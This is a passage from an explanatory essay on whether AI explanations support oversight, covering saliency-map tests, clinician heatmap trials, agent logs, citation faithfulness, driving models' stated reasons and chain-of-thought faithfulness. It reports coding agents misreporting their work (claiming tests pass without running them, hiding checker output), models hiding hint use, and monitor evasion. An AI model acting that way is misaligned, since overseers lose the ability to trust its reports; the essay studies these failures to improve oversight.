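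Derivatives only describe small changes, so a map based on them can be badly wrong. Suppose the database agent's instructions mention twice that the database is live. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the first mention is present and 0 if it is absent, and define *x*₂ the same way for the second. Suppose also that the agent's caution is *f* = min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1), so that one mention is enough to make it fully cautious. With both present, the sum is 2 and *f* is capped at 1. Lowering either input slightly leaves *f* at 1, so both derivatives are zero and the map is blank. Yet removing both mentions would reduce the agent's caution from 1 to 0. An overseer who trusted the map would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored them.

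Integrated Gradients was designed for this problem. It starts from a baseline, here the instructions with neither mention, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the derivatives along the way. In this example both derivatives are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each mention gets a share of 0.5. The shares add up to 1, which is the whole change in *f*. SHAP, the method that gave insulin such prominence in the simulated kidney patients, also produces shares that add up this way.

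### Maps of scrambled models

By 2018 there were many such methods, and researchers often judged them by whether the maps looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two better tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change a great deal. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained networks to memorise the wrong labels, and compared the maps with those of properly trained networks.

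Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that traces the outlines in a picture.

In the Integrated Gradients maps, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the outline of the bird stayed visible through several more rounds. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the map of a partly scrambled network for a genuine explanation.

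*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later challenged the test by showing that its results depend on the task. It used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed. Pictures with only one object make the test less informative, because the trained and random models may both respond to that object's outline.

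Researchers still use the test, and popular methods still do poorly on it. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, scrambled a model's final classifier and measured how well the new maps preserved the old ranking of pixels, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM's score fell to 0.39. The score for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of an image, was still 0.75, and it fell below 0.35 only when the scrambling reached earlier layers. Much of a SmoothGrad map therefore reflected the structure of the photograph rather than what the classifier had learned.

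Whether a heatmap passes a randomisation test can also depend on the measure used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map had a similarity of 0.96 between the versions made before and after its model was completely randomised, a clear failure by that measure. But only 11% of the patches in the brightest tenth were the same, about what chance would produce, which suggests a pass. The overlap in the brightest patches would matter more to an overseer who looks mainly at those.

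*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which offers a checklist for reporting these methods, calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A program that used a model's weights to seed a random pattern of colours would pass them, since the pattern would change whenever the weights did.

### Are attention weights any better?

Attention weights appear to have one advantage over gradients because the model uses them to compute its output. In 2019 researchers debated whether this makes them explanations. They mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design that often had a single set of attention weights close to the output. That made these networks easier to interpret than modern transformers, which have many sets in every layer.

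In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradient-based measures of importance across various language tasks and found that the two were often uncorrelated. They also found very different attention weights that left a model's prediction the same. This can happen when a network stores similar information in several places. If the word "live" has a weight of 0.8, "production" has a weight of 0.1, and the network holds the same information at both positions, swapping the weights changes the heatmap but not the prediction.

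Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depended on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test had to involve the whole model. They proposed four:

- Give every word the same weight, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
- Retrain the model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the weights and reuse them in a simple diagnostic model, to see whether they carry useful information.
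- Train a complete model to make the same predictions with different weights, instead of altering the weights of a finished one.

Convincing alternative weights sometimes existed, but they did badly in the diagnostic model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not shown that attention is useless as an explanation.

Both papers can be right, because learned weights may carry real information about a task, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found, even when a particular prediction does not depend on them. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent took the word "live" into account needs evidence about that particular prediction, so Jain and Wallace's result matters more for oversight. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, described the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon".

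Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, set the dispute aside by considering only tasks where attention weights did agree with measures of importance. Even on those tasks, showing people attention maps as explanations did not improve their trust and reliance in the experiments.

Recent work tends to combine attention weights from many layers into one map, and the results vary by method. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) introduced a map that breaks down, as it should, when the model's attention layers are scrambled. *qZACH-ViT* tested a different combination and found almost perfect similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, although the ranking of patches deteriorated. Knowing that a map comes from attention is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe it.

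### Comparing maps with radiologists

Medical images allow another kind of check, because a specialist can mark where a disease is. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding, such as collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. They scored seven heatmap methods against these outlines. They also scored outlines from a separate group of radiologists in the same way, to show how closely human experts agree.

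They used two measures. The overlap score is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is how often the hottest point on the map falls inside the standard outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average it did 26.6% worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on hit rate. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap score was 76% lower than the radiologists', and it tended to do poorly on findings that were small, intricate or in several places. On two findings, its overlap score was higher than the radiologists'.

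A heatmap can disagree with radiologists and still correctly show what the model used. The model recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the hottest point on the heatmap was on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have been inaccurate, because Grad-CAM's coarse cells are badly suited to thin tubes. Or the model may have relied on something else that tends to appear in X-rays of patients with tubes, in which case the map correctly showed a problem with the model. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know which explanation is right.

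Good agreement can also mislead. In *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad highlighted diseased patches on leaves more often than Grad-CAM did, even though its maps depended less on what the classifier had learned. Diseased patches often stand out from the rest of a leaf, so a method that responds mostly to visual contrast will find many of them whatever the model is doing.

Some researchers avoid relying on human outlines by revealing an image bit by bit, starting with the parts that the map ranks highest, and measuring how quickly the model's prediction recovers. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024), Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on one such measure for chest X-rays, while a random selection of the image scored 0.683. The researchers thought that Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than those of the method that scored best, and advised caution about the measure. Without an independent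 record of what the model used, nobody could tell whether the measure or the researchers' visual judgment was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues of how clinicians evaluate explanations, still describes the lack of an objective standard as an open problem.

### A proof that some maps cannot answer the question

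Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that assign each input feature a share of the change in a model's output from a baseline, so that the shares add up to the whole change. The result is easiest to see in a loan example.

Suppose an applicant earns £40,000 and the baseline is an income of £20,000. Two lenders' models both give a 30% chance of approval at £20,000 and a 60% chance at £40,000, with everything else equal. Because the shares must add up to the difference, income gets 30 percentage points under either model. But above £40,000 the chance of approval keeps rising under the first model and falls under the second, perhaps because the second learned from data in which high declared incomes were often fraudulent. An applicant who wants to know whether earning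 a little more would help gets the same explanation from both lenders, even though it would help only with the first.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem affects any flexible family of models, including most neural networks. If a way of reading the shares is guaranteed to detect some behaviour 70% of the time, it cannot also be guaranteed to clear models without that behaviour more than 30% of the time. Ignoring the shares and answering "yes" at random 70% of the time would do as well. Plain gradients do not have this weakness if the question is about a small enough change, but they can fail when the change is large, as the blank map for the database agent shows.

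The theorem concerns guarantees across all possible models, and the methods might work better on real ones. The researchers therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets and measured each input's actual effect by changing one input at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing at predicting which way an input would move the output and at detecting whether it mattered. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, while people read heatmaps by region.

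They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then testing it directly. A lender, for example, can check whether a higher income would help an applicant by entering a higher income and comparing the model's outputs.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a paper from May 2026, identifies another problem, which arises when inputs overlap. Income and savings tend to rise together, so two equally accurate lending models might rely mainly on different ones. If the lender switches between these models, a ranking of inputs that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of them, unless it leaves income and savings unranked. The paper proves this in a few lines, checked by the proof software Lean, and supplies a template for disclosing unstable rankings. The problem matters to a regulator who approves a model because of its ranking and then finds a different ranking after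 routine retraining. It matters less to an overseer who only asks about the model now in use.

### When the heatmap shows the flaw

Even an accurate heatmap is useful only if people act on what it shows. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

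They diagnosed two patients without AI. For the next six they also saw an AI model's predictions, which came from a reasonably accurate model for three patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see a heatmap with each prediction. Applying the reported changes to the baseline gives these accuracies:

| AI advice | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
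|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | n/a |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than standard advice raised it, and heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 percentage points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians well below their accuracy without AI.

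The bias was visible in the heatmaps. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows this model's heatmap for a patient without pneumonia. The colour is on the bones, which show age, rather than on the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Like the Volvo drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle, they had the evidence in front of them but did not realise what they needed to do. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means.

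### Trials with better results

The best evidence that heatmaps can help comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards using an AI quality score. Those who also saw a heatmap had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and defective boards) of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for those who saw only the score. The workers with heatmaps were more likely to accept the AI's correct judgements, and they overruled 96.9% of its mistakes, compared with 86.4% for those without.

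In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, entirely by reducing false alarms, since the groups with and without heatmaps both found 90.4% of the lesions. Radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI's correct advice more often (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled its wrong advice less often (50.8% against 57.7%). The heatmaps seem to have made them more willing to agree with the AI, which helps on average when the AI is usually right.

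The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only about five images in each experiment, so a few unusual images could have strongly affected the figures on overruling. Still, the difference between the two settings makes sense. A worker can see that a component is missing once the heatmap points to the spot, but a radiologist shown a faint shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion, and may treat the colour as a reason to think so.

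In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, published in May 2025, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also got explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. A small breast-imaging study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, found no improvement from a heatmap alone but a 2.8% improvement when the AI also stated how certain it was.

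Results are worse for mistaken advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students saw a heatmap and then a diagnosis from an AI that was right about only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback generally helped except when the AI was wrong, though the study had no comparison group. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed the heatmaps by hand, so a better algorithm for producing them would not necessarily have helped.

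One reason may be that people do not look more closely at an explanation when they need it most. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (February 2025) reports that doctors in a simulated intensive care unit looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look more at the accompanying explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024).

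Of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 33 explicitly measured trust, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, and two of those found that they did. The explanations in those two studies required clinicians to compare alternatives, one by presenting the evidence for and against a diagnosis and the other by showing similar past cases. Among the more rigorous studies of heatmaps, one found that AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that chance could explain. In another, 45 emergency doctors used AI with Grad-CAM during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

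A rule requiring a heatmap beside every AI diagnosis would therefore probably increase clinicians' trust more reliably than their accuracy. The added trust could be useful if the AI is nearly always right, but the heatmaps would be a poor safeguard against systematic errors, when overseers would most want them to work.

### Finding shortcuts during development

Heatmaps are more useful to developers, who can look at thousands of them and do not have a patient waiting. If the heatmaps keep highlighting bones when the model is supposed to be diagnosing lung disease, a developer has good reason to suspect that it has learned to estimate age. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) argues similarly that attention weights can reveal that a model is focusing on the wrong part of its data, even if they are unreliable as explanations.

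Developers of driverless cars can use maps in a comparable way when they test cars in simulation, where a model might respond to a street for different reasons than it would to a real one. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) compares maps for 96 matched pairs of real and generated images to see whether driving models rely on the same evidence in both. The screen takes about 50 minutes, far less effort than collecting more real driving data. Its maps only partly pass Adebayo's test, since the steering maps still had a correlation of 0.56 with the originals after the researchers randomised the entire model. That would be a serious weakness if the maps were used to certify safety, but it is tolerable in a quick screen for choosing which images to examine next.

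Unlike a doctor at a bedside, a developer can test what a heatmap suggests. If the map highlights a hospital's watermark, the developer can remove the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. The company with the database agent can run a similar test without a heatmap. It can run the job many times on a disposable copy, with instructions that describe the database as live in half of the runs and as a test copy in the other half, and count how often the agent looks for a backup. If the wording makes no difference, the agent is probably not taking it into account, even if a heatmap highlights the word "live".

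A heatmap also covers only the information that reached the model. If an agent did not look up the date of the last backup, that date is not in its input, and the heatmap of its instructions could still look normal.

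## Whether an agent's record shows what it took into account

If the log of an agent's commands contains no query for the date of the last backup, and nobody gave the agent that date, then the agent didn't know the date when it deleted the rows. A query in the log is weaker evidence that the agent took the date into account, because it may have ignored the answer.

### Making agents look first

Some developers build the check into the agent's tools. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, the editing tool rejects changes to any file that the agent has not read in the current conversation. It also stores a fingerprint of the file's contents and prompts the agent to reread the file if they have changed since. Like a driver doing the shoulder check, an agent that complies also gets the information it needs.

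*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose instructions include a similar rule. The paper's reason is that agents most often introduce bugs by editing a file based on a wrong assumption about its contents. The assistant must also open files with a dedicated tool rather than general shell commands, so that the framework can track what the assistant has read.

Rules like these can be precise enough for a program to enforce. *Soteria* (2026), a planning system for agents, requires an agent to make a call that reads a Word document before any call that edits it. Other rules are looser. For example, before submitting coursework, an agent must either look up the assignment or list the available courses, so it could comply without opening the assignment. A company that wants its database agent to check the backup date should therefore name the exact query in its rule, or the agent could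 satisfy the rule by listing the backup folder.

### Citations the model did not need

When an AI system answers questions from documents, its citations are supposed to show which documents it relied on. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the document also influenced the claim. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system answers Berlin and cites a passage that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the model had probably learned the answer in training and may have picked the passage afterwards because it matched the answer. Some systems always write the answer first and then search for sources to attach.

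Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model that its developer had trained to answer from documents. The model first answered questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without context to a different passage, and asked again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the researchers had picked that passage at random, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

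The experiment measured how often one model was misled by a planted phrase, not how many of its ordinary citations were unfaithful. The researchers therefore read too much into the result when they conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" might also look like reasonable support. But the experiment suggests that the model sometimes chose citations by matching words, so a correct citation is weak evidence that a model used the source.

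### The altered-document test

A more direct test is to change the fact in the source. If the passage now gives Bonn as the capital and the model answers "Bonn", the passage influenced the answer. If the model still answers "Berlin", it has relied on its training, which is sensible when the source is wrong, but it should not cite the passage. Wallat and colleagues likewise expect a faithful model to respond to altered information either by changing its statement or by getting it from somewhere else, such as another document or its own memory.

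The same test works for actions. Suppose a company's policy page forbids deletions unless the latest backup is less than 24 hours old, and the latest backup is 30 hours old. The company tries three agents on a disposable copy of the database. It runs each agent 50 times with the original page, 50 times with a reworded page that keeps the same limit, and 50 times with the limit changed to 48 hours. The logs show that all three agents opened the page every time. These invented results give the number of runs in which each agent deleted rows:

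| Policy page | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (24 hours) | 2 | 49 | 1 |
| Reworded (24 hours) | 3 | 48 | 2 |
| Altered (48 hours) | 47 | 49 | 2 |

The reworded page serves as a control because agents vary from run to run and may react to any change in wording. Agent A clearly used the limit. Agent B opened the page but deleted the rows anyway.

Agent C's behaviour didn't change either, but it may have done nothing wrong. Its instructions might set a 24-hour limit that overrides the page, or it might have found an unaltered copy of the policy. It might also have disregarded the page because someone had just edited it to make deletion easier. A company would want an agent to do that if a fraudster had made the edit. The company can investigate by removing the other sources one at a time and rerunning the test.

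The altered fact also has to matter to the decision. If the backup were five hours old, it would meet either limit, so even an agent that read the policy carefully would delete the rows in both cases.

### Summaries and logs

Few people who use coding agents run tests like this, and many rely on the agent's final summary instead of reading the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared summaries with logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary contained four claims. On average, a summary referred to about 9% of the agent's actions.

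A summary has to leave things out, since a complete one would be as long as the log. Summaries that describe checks the agent never made are more worrying. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had searched the text of the test files but had not run any tests.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Often the agent had checked something other than what it described. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had covered the previous version of the software. Another announced "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output so that it saw little more than the number of files checked. An overseer who only confirmed that a check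 appeared in the log would have passed both agents.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. About 23% involved inaccurate reporting by the agent, and that share grew even as corrections and objections became less common overall.

Agents appear to do better at avoiding one kind of dishonesty, reporting a job as done after taking a shortcut. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small coding jobs with a tempting shortcut, and most never did this. The results were more mixed when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code never did. In such cases,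 a log could help separate agents that never opened the documentation from agents that read it and went along with the user anyway.

Checking summaries against logs by hand is slow, but AI models can do much of it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that looks for the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. A carelessly chosen checker could make matters worse. On 99 claims that were hard to match to the log, the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used as a judge accepted 66, while a person accepted 36.

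Even a complete log of an agent's actions leaves out its reasons. An agent that disables one line of a failing test might be removing an outdated check or hiding a fault. *EPISTEME* (2026) proposes that the software around an agent should refuse to run a command until the agent declares what kind of action it is and gives a reason for it. The software then compares the declaration with what the command did. This should expose an agent that says it is only reading a file and then changes it, but it is less likely to expose one that describes the change accurately and gives a false reason.

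### Driving models that give their reasons

Some driving models write a reason before each manoeuvre. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, for example, takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and plans a path for the next six seconds.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how to train a driving model to give explanations that match its planned path. The model first learns to imitate driving clips paired with explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good driving, for explanations that a larger model grades highly, and for consistency between the two. A program scores consistency as 1 if the stated manoeuvre matches the planned path in both speed and steering, and as 0 otherwise.

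The consistency reward was essential. When NVIDIA rewarded a small version of the model only for the quality of its explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell from 0.62 to 0.53, meaning the explanations were more convincing but described what the car would do less accurately. Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 without lowering the grade.

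Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a model could write an explanation perfectly consistent with its path without using that explanation to compute the path. Alpamayo's design permits this because, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the component that plans the path can draw directly on the images and the car's recent motion as well as on the written reasoning.

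Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a model's planned path depends on its stated decision. They rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, the most responsive of the four models, rewriting the decision moved the path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of normal text generally mattered more than its meaning.

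They also altered the scene by using software to erase objects that three of the models had given as reasons, such as a stopped truck. The new explanations stopped citing the erased object, which suggests that they respond to what is in front of the car. But the new path did not always match the new explanation.

Finally, Manalu and colleagues checked whether the directions stated by unaltered models matched their paths. On one dataset, they matched in 187 of the 202 scenes where AutoVLA stated a direction, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, no better than a coin toss. The measure is crude, since a car that nudges left on a road that bends right may still end up to the right. AutoVLA's words predicted its path well even though changing their meaning had little effect, presumably because the words and the path both follow from what the cameras show. An overseer could use AutoVLA's explanations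 to predict which way it will turn, but not to find out why it turns that way.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on unusual situations such as road closures and accidents. The planned path departed from the written reasoning in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. For eight of the models, carrying out the stated actions would have improved the driving. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which planned better paths than they described. Both drove about as well when the researchers hid the written reasoning from the component that plans the path. The mismatch therefore did not make these two models drive worse, but it makes their explanations much less useful to a crash investigator.

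Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *CausalDriveBench* that models better at answering questions about what would change a car's behaviour were not reliably better at adjusting their own paths when given such a change.

It may be possible to strengthen the link. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with a critic that scored whether its reasoning matched the scene and was consistent from step to step. The trained model was 1.6 times as responsive to rare, artificially altered scenes as a leading model. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1's driving in simulation and on real roads. But Manalu and colleagues and Wagner and colleagues compared explanations with planned paths on recorded or edited scenes, so their results do not show how well the explanations would match the car's driving over a real journey.

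### A file for one decision

Investigators and customers often want to know about a single decision rather than how a system usually behaves. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations practise reconstructing one. In a proof drill, staff pick a recent case that AI influenced and assemble a file on it within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The file would contain:

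- a timestamped trail of the input, the system's output, any human edits and the action taken
- the version of the model in use, with its instructions and settings
- the inputs that materially shaped the outcome, and where they came from
- the person responsible, the checks they made and any changes that followed.

Some laws already require logs, as a later section describes, but an organisation can keep logs and still be unable to explain one customer's case. Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm whose AI tool ranks a safety complaint as low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record that links the complaint to the ranking. He would treat this as a sign of weak controls rather than proof of wrongdoing. To keep the paperwork manageable, he would require a file on a case only where the AI's output changed a consequential step.

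The hardest part of the file to supply is the list of inputs that shaped the outcome, because a log records only what reached the system. The department could run an altered-document test for the benefit applicant who suspects that her religion counted against her. It would process her claim many times with a different religion on the form and compare the refusal rates. The department would need the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. The test could also miss discrimination if the system had inferred her religion from her name as well.

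## Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

A log records what information reached an agent. To find out how the agent used it, an overseer can read the agent's chain of thought. How reliable that text is depends largely on whether the agent needed to write it to reach its answer.

### Why some problems need the text

The necessity argument says that a model needs written text on hard tasks. It applies to steps that depend on each other, because a model can do only a limited number of those in one pass through its layers. For example, if a company's directory lists each employee's manager on a separate page, a model asked to name the person ten levels above Anna cannot look up the fourth manager until it knows who the third is.

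A problem can take a lot of work without any step depending on another. Checking whether any of 500 orders is above £10,000 takes 500 comparisons, but none depends on the result of another, so a model could in principle make them all in one pass, without long reasoning.

On an easy problem, the model can have the answer before it writes anything. Emmons and colleagues warn that the chain of thought may then be a rationalisation with no connection to the real computation. A model that has memorised 7 × 8 = 56 can still write out 7 × 5 = 35, 7 × 3 = 21 and 35 + 21 = 56, and a reader could not tell this from a real calculation. A single chain can also contain both kinds of text, for example if the model needs the first ten lines to reach its answer and then writes twenty more that don't affect it.

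### Hints that models did not mention

Researchers can look for rationalisations by deliberately biasing a model's answer and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the bias. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which wrote out their reasoning only when prompted to. One of their prompts started with worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and to write plausible arguments for it. Biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

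Developers had not trained those models to reason before answering, so in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on two models with that training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked its chain of thought for an acknowledgement that it had used the hint. After they adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance, the rate of acknowledgement was 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

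These rates are low if written reasoning is meant to show readers what influenced a decision. The usual reply is that the models didn't need to write about the hints, because they could see that a professor favours option D and choose D without working anything out. The experiment therefore tested whether models tend to mention an influence that is easy to act on, and left open whether they can hide one that is difficult to act on.

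The models in Chen's study acknowledged hints less often on hard science questions than on easier ones, with a relative drop of 44% for Claude and 32% for DeepSeek-R1. This result is compatible with the reply above, though it seems to contradict it, because the questions were harder but the hints were as easy to use as before. A hint is also more useful to a model when the question is hard.

In August 2025, the research group METR repeated Chen's experiment with harder hints, which the model had to work through to get the answer. When a hint was too complicated to use without writing, the chain of thought almost always showed that the model had used it. Scott Emmons and others at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that year about models trying to avoid detection. They concluded that hard enough tasks force a model to reveal its reasoning, and that models at the time struggled to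 evade monitors on such tasks. There are exceptions, including the 2026 failures mentioned earlier, where monitors missed problems even though the model needed to write out its reasoning.

The reply is therefore fairly sound, but it offers limited reassurance to the company with the database agent. A model can notice the word "live", or the religion on a benefit applicant's form, about as easily as it can notice which option a professor prefers. Many of the influences that overseers most want to know about are ones a model can act on without writing any reasoning.

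### Answers that come before the reasoning

A hint experiment can show that the written reasoning leaves something out, but not when the model settled on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find that moment in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to answer.

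They took each chain of thought up to some point and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the model's activations up to that point. Ordinary probes, which look at one token at a time, did little better than guessing, so the researchers used a kind that learns which tokens to give most weight.
- In forced answering, they cut the chain short and made the model choose A, B, C or D immediately.
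- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the model had settled on. It could also reply that the text did not yet show one, which discouraged it from working out the answer itself.

If the probe and the forced answer are right much earlier than the monitor, the model has an answer that its text has not yet revealed. Boppana and colleagues call the text between those two points performative.

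On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning of the chain, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually together, which suggests that the models were using the text to work out the answer.

To put a number on the difference, the researchers compared how fast the methods improved. Suppose the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 30% to 95% over a chain, while the probe's climbs from 75% to 95%. The monitor gains 65 points and the probe 20, so the gap between the rates is 0.45. A gap near zero means that each piece of text told the monitor about as much as it added to the model's own progress. These were the average gaps between the probe and the monitor:

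| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1's results fit the necessity argument almost perfectly. GPT-OSS's results fit it less well, because its gap on hard questions was still about half as large as its gap on easy ones. Performative text is less likely on hard questions but still possible.

Difficulty also depends on the model. The researchers ran the probe on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could predict the full-size model's answer early in the chain, but its accuracy on the smallest model started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out in its written reasoning.

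"Theater" is a rather harsh word for some of this. A model that already has a probable answer may keep writing to check it, and forcing it to answer early can produce a guess that it would later have dropped. The best evidence that the extra text on easy questions did little is that stopping the model as soon as the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, with similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved only 30%.

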